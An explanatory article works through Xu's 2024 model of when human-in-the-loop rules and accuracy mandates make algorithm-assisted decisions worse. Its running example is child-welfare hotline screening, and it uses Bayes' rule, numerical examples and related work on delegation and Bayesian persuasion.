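# When human-in-the-loop rules and accuracy mandates make decisions worse

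## What are the two rules, and what would it mean for them to make decisions worse?

In algorithm-assisted decision making, an official, a doctor or another professional receives a computed prediction about a case before deciding it. One well-documented example is the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. When someone calls to report suspected neglect, a caseworker can search the county's records on the family. In August 2016, the county added a program that condenses those records into a risk score from 1 to 20. After taking the call and seeing the score, the caseworker decides whether to send an investigator or close the report.

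Rules for such systems tend to take one of two forms. A human-in-the-loop rule requires a person to make or approve each decision. An accuracy mandate requires the algorithm's own predictions to be as accurate as possible or to reach a stated minimum accuracy. *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) shows that either rule could make decisions worse when the system's designer and the human decision-maker want different things. The designer (here the county agency) builds the system and sets its goal. The decision-maker (here the caseworker) sees the algorithm's output and may make the decision. Xu calls them the "principal" and the "agent".

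### The case for each rule

The argument for keeping a person involved is that people have information the program lacks and can catch its mistakes. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together*, studied a similar tool in a Colorado county. Its score summarized a family's past contact with child-welfare services and did not include the new allegation. A child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse could therefore score low, even though state law requires an investigation. A child with a long history would probably score high even if the new call described nothing that the law counts as abuse. Anyone who has heard the call has private information, meaning knowledge of the case that the algorithm lacks.

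A technical fault in Allegheny County created an unplanned test of how caseworkers respond to the program's mistakes. The fault fed the program wrong inputs, so caseworkers saw incorrect scores for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) examined the decisions from August 2016 to December 2017. Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, caseworkers sent an investigator in almost 60% of the cases where the displayed score was too low, and in around 30% of the others. At the top of the scale, the program flagged reports for "mandatory" investigation. A caseworker could still close a flagged report with a supervisor's approval, although Xu describes this step as automatic. Caseworkers investigated only 66% of flagged reports, and 57% of those flagged in error.

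"Correct" in that study means the score the program should have shown, not the truth about the child. Still, among the families investigators visited in the 11-to-15 band, they opened a case for more than half of those whose displayed score was too low, against 15% of the rest. De-Arteaga and colleagues suspect it helped that caseworkers could search the raw records and had learned the job before any score existed, so it is unclear how newer staff would do. In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other*, Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026) describe cases where the person is right and the algorithm wrong as relatively uncommon. They call these "broken leg" cases, a term from the psychologist Paul Meehl, because a broken leg is the sort of plain fact that overturns a forecast based on someone's past habits.

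The argument for accuracy is that whoever receives a better prediction is free to ignore it, so at worst they do as well as before. A theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which Xu relies on, shows that this holds for anyone who updates their beliefs correctly, whatever is at stake. But the theorem is about a single person who receives the information and acts on it for their own ends. In the hotline office, the agency chooses what the program predicts, and someone else acts on the prediction.

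### Bayes' rule, with numbers

Both arguments depend on what information does to a belief. Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the answer. Take 100 reports, of which 60 warrant investigation. Before looking at any one of them, the caseworker should put its probability at 60%. The caseworker then forms an impression, worrying or reassuring, which is right 80% of the time in either direction. Of the 60 reports that warrant investigation, 48 leave a worrying impression and 12 a reassuring one. Of the other 40, 8 worry the caseworker and 32 reassure. Hence:

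P(warranted, given a worrying impression) = 48 / (48 + 8) ≈ 86%

P(warranted, given a reassuring impression) = 12 / (12 + 32) ≈ 27%

The calculation is quicker in odds. The odds that the report is serious start at 60 to 40, or 1.5. A worrying impression is four times as likely when the report is serious as when it is not (80% against 20%), so it multiplies the odds by four, to 6, which is a probability of 86%. A reassuring impression divides the odds by four.

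The average of the two probabilities, weighted by how often each result occurs, is the 60% that the caseworker started from. Information spreads beliefs apart without changing their average, and economists use that spread to define "more informative". If the impression were right 90% of the time, the probabilities would be 93% and 14%, both further from 60%, and anyone deciding for themselves would do at least as well with the more accurate impression. Some pairs of tools can't be ranked this way. One may be better at recognising children in danger and the other at recognising children who are safe, so which is more useful depends on what the user cares about.

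Accuracy in the everyday sense, the share of predictions that are correct, is a cruder measure. A program that marked all these reports as serious would be right 60% of the time but add nothing to what the caseworker already knew.

### Cutoffs and the disagreement interval

An agency that has a probability for each call must still decide which calls to investigate. American hotlines receive over 4 million calls a year. According to *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (2021), agencies cannot investigate them all, and each investigation burdens a family. So an agency needs a cutoff, and it investigates only the calls with a probability above it.

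The cutoff for investigating a report depends on the stakes for whoever decides. Suppose the agency values every right decision at 1 and every wrong one at 0. If p is the probability that a report warrants investigation, then investigating is worth p and closing the report is worth 1 − p, so the agency investigates whenever p is above 50%. Suppose the caseworker values right and wrong decisions the same way but also has to do the work of investigating, which subtracts 0.4 from the value of each investigation. Investigating is then worth p − 0.4 to the caseworker and closing the report is still worth 1 − p, so the caseworker investigates only when p is above 70%. Neither wants to leave a child in danger, and at 90% both would send someone at once.

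When the probability is between 50% and 70%, the agency would investigate and the caseworker would not. Xu calls this range the disagreement interval, and its width measures how misaligned their preferences are. Before anyone learns more about a report, the probability is 60%, which is inside the interval. Once the caseworker has formed an impression, the probability is either 86% or 27%. Both are outside the interval, so the agency would make the same choice as the caseworker if it had the same information. The difference in preferences does damage only when the evidence leaves someone's estimate inside the interval.

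It is unclear how realistic this gap is, because Xu assumes that investigating is a burden on the caseworker but does not measure it. In both Allegheny and the Colorado county, the staff who screen reports hand the visit to an investigator, so the burden on the person deciding may be smaller than the story implies, or may come from something else, such as knowing that colleagues are overstretched. The gap could also run the other way if a caseworker who fears blame for missing a child in danger investigates at probabilities where the agency would not. Keddell and Hyslop's *Networked Decisions*, which drew on interviews and focus groups with child-protection social workers in New Zealand, starts from the observation that outcomes differ even when cases are similar. Workers may have different cutoffs, or they may have the same cutoff but read a file differently.

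### Worse than what?

To tell whether a rule has made decisions worse, we need to compare four arrangements. The first is the person alone, deciding without the prediction. In the running example, the caseworker alone gets 80 of 100 reports right, correctly sending an investigator on 48 and correctly closing 32. The second is the algorithm alone, where the agency acts on the prediction using its own cutoff. The third is the person with the algorithm, which is what a human-in-the-loop rule produces. The fourth is an ideal pair, a caseworker and a program that work toward the same goal and use all the information available to either.

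*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) formalizes these ideas. Its baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the person or always following the algorithm. Its benchmark is a perfectly rational decider who sees the case and both recommendations and chooses between them each time. The gap between baseline and benchmark is the most that working together could add in this set-up. Real people perform somewhere below the benchmark, and quite possibly below the baseline too.

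A person and an algorithm working together can do worse than the better of the two alone, or worse than both, and these are different failures. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment, published before mid-2023, that used the same design for several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the algorithm alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the algorithm 69%. The algorithm made people more accurate, but the combination was still less accurate than the algorithm alone. In classifying images of birds, the algorithm scored 73%, people 81% and the combination 90%, which was better than either alone. Researchers call this complementarity or synergy. If the combination had scored 50% on the hotel reviews, it would have been worse than both, and removing either the person or the algorithm would have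 improved accuracy. At 69%, a critic can reasonably argue that the algorithm should decide alone, but not that people did better without it.

These comparisons count correct answers, as do the formal definitions of synergy in Campagner and colleagues. That is enough for an agency with a 50% cutoff, which considers both kinds of mistake equally bad. An agency that considered a missed case three times as bad as a needless investigation would set its cutoff at 25%, and could reasonably prefer a process that made more errors in total but missed fewer children. In Xu's model, "worse" always means worse by the designer's aims. Those aims could be wrong, and a caseworker who hesitates to send investigators into people's homes may have good reason.

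The accuracy of a prediction tells us even less about the quality of the decision that follows. Green and Chen (2019) argued in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* that debate about risk scores had focused too much on the models' statistical properties and too little on what people do with them. The Colorado tool shows why even a careful user can make a poor decision with an accurate prediction. It predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. The screening team wants to know whether an investigation now would help, which even a perfect forecast of removals would not tell them. Of the children with the highest score, 30% had already been investigated in the previous year.

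### Conflicting aims, mistaken beliefs, lack of effort

A person who shares the agency's aims can still fail to improve on an algorithm. Suppose the score puts a family at 30%, and the new allegation would leave a careful reader with a worrying impression, which is right 80% of the time, as before. If the impression and the score err independently (a generous assumption, since caseworkers can look up nearly all the records that go into the score), Bayes' rule gives 63%, and the agency would want an investigation. A caseworker with the 70% cutoff reasons perfectly but closes the report because their aims conflict with the agency's. A second caseworker shares the agency's 50% cutoff but wrongly believes such impressions are right only 65% of the time, so they arrive at 44% and close it too. A third has the agency's cutoff and judges their own reliability accurately, but they see the low score,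 skim the allegation and close the report without forming an impression. The agency might not be able to tell from its files which of the three it employs.

The remedies differ. Guo and colleagues suggest that information about an algorithm's past accuracy may correct mistaken beliefs about it, while people who lack the motivation to process what is on the screen need better incentives or an interface that makes them think before they answer. Information about the score's accuracy would not change the decisions of the caseworker with the 70% cutoff, who already has the probability right.

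Popular accounts of the problem mostly concern beliefs. In-Mind's *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article for general readers, attributes the problem to people's habit of underestimating AI systems and trusting human judgment more, and above all to their need to feel useful. That need is hard to classify because it is a preference about one's own role in the decision, rather than an error or a preference about which families deserve an investigation. Xu's model leaves out biased updating and effort by assuming that the human decision-maker follows Bayes' rule and has private information of fixed quality. Xu leaves the task of distinguishing biased preferences from biased updating in real data to future work.

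### What Xu claims

When the designer and the human decision-maker have different cutoffs, and the human's private information can never settle a case beyond doubt, leaving the decision to the human after some predictions is strictly worse for the designer than acting on the prediction directly. Under the same conditions, the most informative algorithm available is strictly worse than no algorithm in some situations.

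Both results prove that harmful cases can occur, but not how common they are. The human-in-the-loop result compares the combination of person and algorithm only with the algorithm alone, and the accuracy mandate result compares it only with the person working without an algorithm, so neither result by itself shows that the combination does worse than both. Xu's discussion goes further than the proofs when it calls the poor performance of human-machine teams "not only understandable, but even expected" if nobody addresses misaligned preferences. That is a claim about how often teams perform poorly, which only measurement can support.

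Some evidence suggests the opposite. In the Colorado trial, which ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children, teams saw the algorithm's score for a random selection of families and kept full authority over whom to investigate. Grimon and Mills found 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury among the children whose teams had the score, with no rise in the number of investigations. They also estimate that teams with the score did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but they had to reconstruct that comparison because legal and practical constraints ruled out letting the algorithm decide for any of the families.

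## When does giving a person the final say make decisions worse?

Xu's model can produce results as good as those in Colorado or bad ones, depending on how far the caseworker's own impression of a report can move their judgment from the algorithm's prediction, and on where that judgment ends up.

### The model

A report either warrants investigation or does not, and there are two possible actions, investigating it or closing it. The agency and the caseworker begin with the same probability that it warrants investigation. Events then happen in this order:

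1. The agency chooses an algorithm.
2. The algorithm produces a prediction for the report, which the agency and the caseworker both see.
3. The agency either acts on the prediction, using its own cutoff, or delegates, meaning that it leaves the report to the caseworker.
4. If the agency delegates, the caseworker combines the prediction with a private impression, worrying or reassuring, and takes whichever action they prefer.

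A human-in-the-loop rule removes the choice in step 3, so the agency must always delegate.

The agency never sees the caseworker's impression, but it knows the caseworker's cutoff and how reliable such impressions are. It cannot pay the caseworker for good results. The model allows the agency and the caseworker almost any preferences, as long as both would investigate a report they were certain was serious and close one they were certain was not. Xu shows in an appendix that it is never worth delegating to a caseworker who would close every report regardless of the evidence.

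Xu's paper is a working paper, last revised in February 2024, but its proofs are short and anyone can check the examples with a calculator. The examples below use the same numbers as before. The agency's cutoff is 50%, the caseworker's is 70%, and the caseworker's impression is right 80% of the time. The percentages are illustrations computed from the model, and nobody has measured them in a hotline office.

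Since Bengt Holmström's work in the 1970s, economists have studied delegation to a well-informed person whose aims differ from the delegator's. Anesi and Seidmann (2009), in *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, describe his standard example. An expert knows the right number for a decision, such as a budget, but always wants a somewhat higher one than their boss does. The boss does best by letting the expert choose freely up to a cap. The cap should be lower the more biased the expert is, and a very biased expert should get no choice at all. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, worked out the best set of permitted choices for more general preferences.

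In Lou's (2021) *Optimal Delegation with Information Manipulation*, the boss controls both what the expert learns and which options the expert may choose. Under fairly general conditions, the best combination leads the expert to choose exactly the permitted option the boss would want. Lou's boss cannot process the information personally, whereas the agency in Xu's model can see the prediction and act on it. Xu's model also has only two actions, so the agency cannot set a cap and must either permit both actions or pick one itself.

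### When the caseworker's information helps

Proposition 1 in Xu's paper gives an exact test. Delegating a report is strictly better for the agency than acting on the prediction if, and only if,

belief after a reassuring impression < both cutoffs < belief after a worrying impression.

In other words, the caseworker's two possible final beliefs must lie on opposite sides of the disagreement interval. As the earlier example showed, reports with a prediction of 60% pass this test, and delegating them gets 80% right instead of 60%.

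If the two beliefs are on opposite sides of the interval, the caseworker closes or investigates the report just as the agency would have with the caseworker's information. That information is worth having because it changes which action is best.

Now suppose the beliefs are not on opposite sides, so the test fails. If the caseworker would take the same action after either impression, the agency could take that action itself and gains nothing by delegating. Otherwise, the caseworker investigates after a worrying impression and closes the report after a reassuring one. Because the test failed, the reassuring impression must leave the caseworker's belief between 50% and 70%, where the agency would still investigate. The agency therefore wants an investigation after either impression, and it loses each time the caseworker closes a report.

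The introduction to Xu's paper states the condition more loosely, requiring only that the agency would make the same decision as the caseworker if it had the same information. This is slightly too broad, because it includes cases where the agency gains nothing by asking the caseworker. If the prediction is 99%, for example, even a reassuring impression only lowers the probability to 96%, so both would always investigate.

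Xu's Corollary 2, which follows from Proposition 1, states that delegation can help only if the caseworker's two possible final beliefs are further apart than the width of the disagreement interval, here 20 percentage points. An impression that would leave the caseworker's belief at either 55% or 65% could therefore never justify delegation. But a large enough gap does not guarantee that delegation helps, because both beliefs can still lie on the wrong side of one of the cutoffs.

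### Reports with a prediction of 90%

Of 100 reports with a prediction of 90%, 90 warrant investigation, so the odds are 9 to 1. A worrying impression multiplies the odds by four, raising the probability to 97%, and the caseworker investigates. A reassuring impression divides the odds by four, to 2.25 to 1. This lowers the probability to 69%, just under the caseworker's cutoff, so the caseworker doesn't investigate.

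The caseworker forms a reassuring impression of 26 of the 100 reports: 8 of the 10 that do not warrant investigation and 18 of the 90 that do. They close all 26, making 18 mistakes, and needlessly investigate 2 others. They get 80 reports right, while the agency would get 90 right by investigating every report. The two final beliefs are 28 points apart, which satisfies Corollary 2, but both are above 50%, so the reports fail the test in Proposition 1.

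The caseworker has reasoned correctly, but the agency would still investigate at 69% even if it knew the impression was reassuring. The impression therefore has no value to the agency on these reports, and delegating them can only do harm.

Harmful predictions like this one exist whenever the two cutoffs differ and the caseworker's impressions are never conclusive (Proposition 9). You can find one by choosing any belief inside the disagreement interval and applying Bayes' rule in reverse. For example, a reassuring impression here divides the odds by four, so the caseworker ends up at 60% (odds of 1.5) if the prediction was 86% (odds of 6). At 60%, they close the report against the agency's wishes. A conclusive reassuring impression would have taken the probability to zero, and both would have agreed to close.

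The same calculation gives the full range of harmful predictions for this caseworker. The disagreement interval runs from 50% to 70%, or odds of 1 to 2.33. Multiplying these odds by four gives 4 to 9.33, so the harmful predictions run from 80% to just over 90%.

| Prediction | What the caseworker does | Share right if the caseworker decides | Share right if the agency acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 37% | Closes every report | 63% to 100% | The same |
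| About 37% to 80% | Follows their impression | 80% | 50% to 80% |
| 80% to just over 90% | Follows their impression | 80% | 80% to 90% |
| Above that | Investigates every report | 90% to 100% | The same |

The 90% example is close to the worst case, because the loss grows from zero at a prediction of 80% to ten points at the top of the range. The caseworker improves on the algorithm over a much wider range of predictions, by as much as 30 points when the prediction is 50%.

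A caseworker who fears blame for missing a child in danger could make decisions worse by the same amount when the predicted risk is low. Suppose their cutoff for investigating is 30% and the prediction is 10%. A worrying impression raises their estimate to 31%, so they investigate, although the agency would not. Again, they get 80% of the reports right, compared with 90% for the agency.

The losses can be larger if the caseworker knows very little. Suppose a caseworker with the 70% cutoff has impressions that are right only 60% of the time. If the prediction is 60%, even a worrying impression raises their estimate to only 69%, so they close every report and get 40% right. The agency would get 60% right by investigating all of them.

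### Why a better-informed caseworker can do more harm

Proposition 3 shows that delegating more readily to people who know more can backfire under a human-in-the-loop rule. The reports with a prediction of 90% again provide an example, this time with three caseworkers who have the same 70% cutoff but differ in how reliable their impressions are.

A caseworker whose impressions are right 70% of the time never overrides the prediction. The probability is still 79% after a reassuring impression, so they investigate every report and get 90% right. A caseworker whose impressions are right 80% of the time overrides the prediction after every reassuring impression and gets 80% right, as before. One whose impressions are right 95% of the time does the same, but their reassuring impressions lower the probability to 32%, at which the agency would also close the report, and they get 95% right.

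Giving the caseworker the final say does harm when the caseworker's information is between about 79% and 90% reliable. Information in that range is reliable enough to change the caseworker's decision about a report, but not the agency's. Xu shows that the harm occurs only when both would take the action the caseworker likes less if they relied on the prediction alone. Otherwise, delegating to a better-informed caseworker is at least as good for the agency.

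### What the option not to delegate can and cannot do

An agency can avoid this harm if it can choose between acting and delegating after it sees each prediction. For reports with a prediction of 90%, it would act on the prediction if the caseworker's reliability were 70% or 80%, making 90% of decisions correct, and delegate if it were 95%, making 95% correct. By Proposition 4, a better-informed caseworker never leaves an agency with this option worse off. Extra information begins to do harm only at predictions where the agency was previously indifferent between delegating and acting, so the agency can act at those predictions and get the same result as before.

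An agency can make better decisions by choosing report by report whether to delegate to a person than by choosing once for all reports. Suppose half of the reports have a prediction of 60% and half have one of 90%, and a person gets 80% right in each half. The agency gets 75% right if it acts on every prediction and 80% right if it delegates every report. If it delegates only the reports at 60% and acts on those at 90%, it gets 85% right. Xu points out that choosing once between a fully automated system and a person in every decision is a different problem from choosing report by report.

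Proposition 4 depends on there being only two kinds of impression. Among 100 reports with a prediction of 60%, the caseworker who is right 80% of the time investigates, as before, the 56 that leave a worrying impression and gets 80 of the 100 right. Suppose this caseworker learns to divide the 56 into 36 alarming reports, of which 35 warrant investigation, and 20 mildly worrying ones, of which 13 do. The probability for the mildly worrying reports is 65%, so the caseworker starts closing them. Closing them gets 7 of the 20 right, while investigating them got 13 right, so the total falls from 80 to 74.

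Acting on the prediction would get only 60 right, so the agency should still delegate. It would have preferred that the caseworker had not learned the distinction, and the option not to delegate doesn't help. The test in Proposition 1 also fails in this example, because delegation is worthwhile even though one of the caseworker's possible beliefs lies inside the disagreement interval.

Anesi and Seidmann found something similar in Holmström's setting. When the expert's bias is moderate, the boss would do better with some "amateur" who cannot tell certain situations apart than with the expert, even though the boss sets the permitted choices optimally. So the freedom to act on the prediction always keeps the agency from doing worse than the algorithm alone, but the agency may still do better with a less expert person.

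### What happens when the disagreement grows

The agency never gains when the caseworker's cutoff moves further from the agency's, whether or not the agency has the option to act (Proposition 6). The move widens the disagreement interval, which adds beliefs at which the caseworker makes a choice the agency would reject and changes nothing at any other belief.

The effect can be abrupt. When the prediction is 90%, a caseworker with a 65% cutoff investigates even after a reassuring impression and gets 90% of cases right. A caseworker with a 70% cutoff closes the case after a reassuring impression and gets 80% right. When the prediction is 60%, the caseworker with a 70% cutoff still gets 80% right. One with a 90% cutoff closes every case, because even a worrying impression raises the probability to only 86%, and so gets 40% right, fewer than the agency would get by investigating them all.

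Proposition 6 compares two caseworkers only when one's disagreement interval contains the other's. It does not rank a caseworker with a cutoff of 30% against one with a cutoff of 70%, because they err in opposite directions. It also assumes the agency's preferences stay fixed. If the gap widens because the agency now values investigations more, its payoff may rise, but only because it gives more credit for the same decisions.

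*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) reaches a related conclusion about people delegating to AI systems. A person who is willing to let an agent make any decision needs the agent's values to match their own almost perfectly. But if the agent can take on problems that an alternative could not, a capable agent with somewhat different values may still be the better choice on balance. A human-in-the-loop rule is narrower because it covers only one kind of decision, but it too applies whatever the prediction is. Proposition 9 shows that even a small difference in cutoffs then makes the rule harmful at some predictions, though whether it is harmful overall depends on the whole caseload.

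### When the rule helps

Suppose that half of all reports warrant investigation, and that the algorithm gives half of the reports a 30% chance of warranting it and the other half a 70% chance. An agency that acts on these predictions closes the reports at 30%, investigates those at 70%, and is right 70% of the time.

Suppose a human-in-the-loop rule requires the agency to delegate every report to the caseworker with the 70% cutoff. Among the reports at 70%, the caseworker's impression moves the probability to 37% or 90%, so the caseworker follows it and gets 80% right. Among the reports at 30%, even a worrying impression raises the probability only to 63%, so the caseworker closes every report and gets 70% right. Over the whole caseload, the caseworker gets 75% right. The rule is still worth having because this is five points better than automation, although a caseworker who shared the agency's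 cutoff would get 80% right.

If the agency replaces this algorithm with one whose predictions are 10% and 90%, automation gets 90% right. The caseworker still closes every report with the low prediction and gets 90% of those right, but overrides some of the high predictions and gets 80% of those right. The total is 85%, so the same rule with the same caseworker now lowers accuracy by five percentage points. A legislature could adopt a human-in-the-loop rule for good reasons when algorithms are weak and find it harmful once the algorithms improve. The weaker algorithm, with its predictions of 30% and 70%, also makes the caseworker's decisions worse than having no algorithm would. With no prediction, the caseworker would start at 50%, follow their impression and get 80% right.

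### How much depends on the assumptions

To apply Proposition 1, the agency has to know the caseworker's cutoff and how reliable their impressions are. Small errors in either could matter a lot. At a prediction of 90%, a caseworker with a cutoff of 69% would investigate every report and get 90% right, while one with a cutoff of 70% would get 80% right. No agency could measure its staff's preferences that precisely. In a real office, accuracy would probably change more gradually as cutoffs rose, since caseworkers differ. If half of them had a cutoff of 65% and half had a cutoff of 75%, together they would get 85% of these reports right. The agency could still estimate whether delegation helps on average, but it would need to separate disagreement from private knowledge, which Xu acknowledges is difficult.

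A firm can also limit a person's discretion without knowing so much about them. Frankel (2019), in *Selecting Applicants*, considers a firm that sees job applicants' test results and a manager who interviews them. The manager may have useful impressions but may also favor people they like. If the firm knows how biased and how well informed the manager is, it should fix the share of applicants the manager may accept at each test result, so that the last person accepted at one score is as good as the last person accepted at any other. When quality, test results, impressions and biases all follow bell curves, the firm need only require the accepted applicants to have a certain average score.

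If the firm does not know how well informed or biased the manager is, requiring a minimum average score can still be the best policy under some further conditions. Well-informed or strongly biased managers will choose applicants whose average score just meets the minimum, and the rest will choose applicants with a higher average. Xu's model, which has an all-or-nothing choice, leaves out this intermediate policy. The policy applies most naturally when one person handles many cases and the number to accept is fixed.

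The kind of bias matters too. Frankel's manager disagrees with the firm about which applicants to accept, whereas the caseworker with the 70% cutoff ranks reports by probability just as the agency would and only wants to investigate fewer of them. If the agency knew how many reports it wanted investigated, it could remove this conflict by setting that number and letting the caseworker choose which ones. Setting a number would not help if the caseworker went easier on some families than on others.

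The assumption that people update correctly is harder to defend. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* describes an online fact-checking experiment in which people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the precision of their own information. This error can make the harm much worse. Suppose the caseworker with the 70% cutoff forms impressions that are right 70% of the time but believes they are right 80% of the time. When the prediction is 90%, a reassuring impression should lower their estimate to 79%, but they lower it to 69% and close the report. They decide 70% of these cases correctly, while a caseworker with the same information who knew how accurate their impressions were would decide 90% correctly.

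Mistakes can also cancel out. A caseworker who is right 80% of the time but believes they are right only 75% of the time would put the probability at 75% after a reassuring impression and go ahead with the investigation. They would get 90% of cases right, because underestimating their own accuracy offsets their reluctance to investigate. Xu suggests that people's failure to update correctly is a further reason to expect harm from these rules. That may be true, and the fact-checking experiment gives it some support, but the propositions do not prove it.

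The calculations also still assume, generously, that errors in the caseworker's impression are independent of errors in the score. Suppose the algorithm predicts 90%, and a caseworker is reassured by the same records that went into the score. If the caseworker allowed for the overlap, their estimate would stay above 70% and they would investigate. Without that adjustment, they would be overriding the algorithm because of evidence already included in the score.

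Finally, the harm exists only by the designer's own standard. Suppose the 0.4 that the caseworker subtracts for each investigation is a fair measure of the burden on the family, and the agency has ignored it. The algorithm investigates all 100 reports with a prediction of 90%, so its decisions are worth 90 for the correct ones minus 40 for the burden, or 50. The caseworker makes only 80 correct decisions but carries out 74 investigations, so their decisions are worth 80 minus 29.6, or 50.4, slightly more than the algorithm's.

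## When does a more accurate algorithm make decisions worse?

An accuracy mandate takes away the agency's choice of what the algorithm predicts. In Xu's model, that can do harm even if no human-in-the-loop rule stops the agency from acting on the prediction itself. The examples below again use illustrative figures, keeping the agency's 50% cutoff, the caseworker's 70% cutoff and impressions that are right 80% of the time.

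### Why information cannot hurt someone who decides alone

Suppose an agency owns two programs, and anyone could reproduce the second program's output by randomly changing some of the first's. Statisticians call this "garbling". Someone with the first program could garble its output and then decide exactly as they would have with the second, so they can't do worse with the first if they choose for themselves.

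Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, called one source of information more informative than another if, whatever actions were available, a person could achieve with it every expected loss they could achieve with the other. He proved that a source is always more informative than a garbled copy of itself. He also proved the converse for problems with two possible states of the world, such as a report that either warrants investigation or does not, but did not yet know whether it held in general. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the finished theorem, which states that three conditions are equivalent: the first source is a garbling of the second, every strategy available with the first is available with the second, and every decision-maker who follows Bayes' rule likes the second at least as much as the first.

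The argument holds only when the same person receives the information and chooses the action. *Comparison of Information Structures for Zero-Sum Games* (2020) points out that when several people have different aims, extra information can hurt some or even all of them. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) describes two firms that make the same good at the same cost and earn the same profit when they choose their quantities simultaneously. If one firm sees the other's quantity before choosing its own, it can earn less, because its rival can now produce more, expecting it to produce less in response.

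The problem is simpler in the hotline office because only one party acts at a time. *Designing Experiments for External Decision Makers* (Iqbal and Rainforth, 2026) studies an experimenter who collects data that someone else will act on by a fixed rule. For rules that depend only on the probabilities implied by the data (the belief), Iqbal and Rainforth prove that more informative data never hurt the experimenter if and only if the experimenter's expected loss under the rule is a concave function of the belief. This means that replacing one belief with two others that average to it never raises the expected loss.

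A caseworker who investigates only reports with predictions above a 70% cutoff fails that test. Suppose this caseworker forms no impressions of their own and receives 200 reports, each with a prediction of 75%. They investigate all 200 and get 150 right. A more informative algorithm then splits the same reports into 100 at 65% and 100 at 85%. The caseworker closes the first group, getting 35 right, and investigates the second, getting 85 right. The number of correct decisions falls from 150 to 120.

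Iqbal and Rainforth divide the experimenter's expected loss into what they would lose by acting on the data themselves and an "incompatibility cost" for having someone else act. If the agency acted on the data itself, it would investigate all 200 reports under either algorithm and make 50 mistakes. The more informative algorithm leads to 30 further mistakes, all of them incompatibility cost. Iqbal and Rainforth argue that an experimenter who prefers less informative data in such a case is not being irrational, because their beliefs and aims have not changed and only the person acting is different.

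An agency that could act on the predictions itself would avoid those 30 mistakes by investigating every report. It would lose nothing by bypassing the caseworker, who in this example knows nothing that the algorithm doesn't. The choice is harder when the caseworker's impressions are useful, because the agency can use them only by letting the caseworker decide.

### Bayesian persuasion

Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, studied how to choose the information that someone else will act on. In their example, a judge faces defendants of whom 30% are guilty. She considers convicting an innocent defendant as bad as acquitting a guilty one, so she convicts when the probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He chooses how to investigate, such as whom to subpoena and which forensic tests to run, but he must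 by law report the full result.

If the prosecutor doesn't investigate, the judge acquits everyone. If his investigation always uncovers the truth, she convicts 30 defendants in every 100. He gets the most convictions from an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. Half of those incriminated are then guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict all 60. She knows how he designed the investigation and reasons correctly about it, but she is still right about only 70 defendants, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone.

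Bayes' rule requires only that the judge's possible beliefs average out to the 30% she started with, so the prosecutor can choose how to spread them. Kamenica and Gentzkow find the best spread with a graph. They plot the sender's payoff at each belief the receiver might hold, then join two points with a straight line. The line's height at the starting belief is the sender's average payoff from information that leads to those two beliefs. For the prosecutor, the best line runs from 0%, where the judge never convicts, to 50%, where she always does. At 30%, the line's height is 60%, which means the judge convicts 60% of the time.

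The sender should disclose everything if the payoff curve is convex (bends upward), because the widest possible spread is then best, and nothing if the curve is concave. In another of their examples, a lobbyist always ends up at one of these extremes, funding either a study that reveals everything or no study at all. The lobbyist should fund the study if the policy they want moves more than half as much as the socially best policy when the facts change, and fund nothing if it moves less than half as much. The judge's and caseworker's cases lie between the extremes because the judge's decision flips suddenly at 50% and the caseworker's at 70%.

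Unlike the prosecutor, who wants one particular decision, the agency wants correct decisions. The caseworker also has private information. Kamenica and Gentzkow handle this by averaging the sender's payoff over everything the receiver might privately know, after which their method works as before. Xu adds the option for the agency to ignore the caseworker and act on its own.

### The point at which the caseworker is just willing to act

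Suppose the agency delegates whenever that is best for it. At a prediction of 36%, the caseworker closes every report, whatever their impression, and is right 64% of the time. At 37%, a worrying impression raises their estimate to just over 70%, so they begin to follow their impressions and are right 80% of the time. A one-point increase in the prediction therefore raises the agency's payoff by 16 points.

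Xu calls the prediction where the jump occurs ρ (the Greek letter rho). Let c be the caseworker's cutoff. Let q1 be the share of reports warranting investigation that leave a worrying impression, and q0 the share of other reports that leave a reassuring one. A worrying impression multiplies the odds by q1/(1 − q0), and at ρ this brings the caseworker exactly to their cutoff:

ρ/(1 − ρ) × q1/(1 − q0) = c/(1 − c)

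Solving for ρ gives

ρ = (1 − q0)c / ((1 − q0)c + q1(1 − c)).

With c at 70% and both q0 and q1 at 80%, the formula gives 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.24), or 36.8%. It applies when the caseworker's cutoff is above the agency's. At exactly 36.8%, a worried caseworker is indifferent between the two actions, and Xu assumes the caseworker then does what the agency prefers.

### When no algorithm is better than the best one

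According to Proposition 10 in Xu's paper, the agency can do strictly better with no algorithm than with the most informative one available. Suppose the best one available is the weaker algorithm from the earlier comparison, which predicts a 30% or 70% chance that a report warrants investigation, when half of all reports do. Under a human-in-the-loop rule, the caseworker gets 75% right with that algorithm and would get 80% right without it.

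Letting the agency choose between delegating to the caseworker and deciding itself does not help. At 70% its best choice is to delegate, and at 30% it would close every report, as the caseworker does, so 75% of decisions are still correct.

The loss comes entirely from the low prediction. Among 100 reports with a prediction of 30%, 38 leave the caseworker with a worrying impression, and 24 of those 38 (63%) warrant investigation. The agency would want all 38 investigated, but only the caseworker can tell which they are, and the caseworker isn't willing to investigate at a probability of 63%. Without the low prediction, the same impression would have put the probability at 80%, and the caseworker would have investigated.

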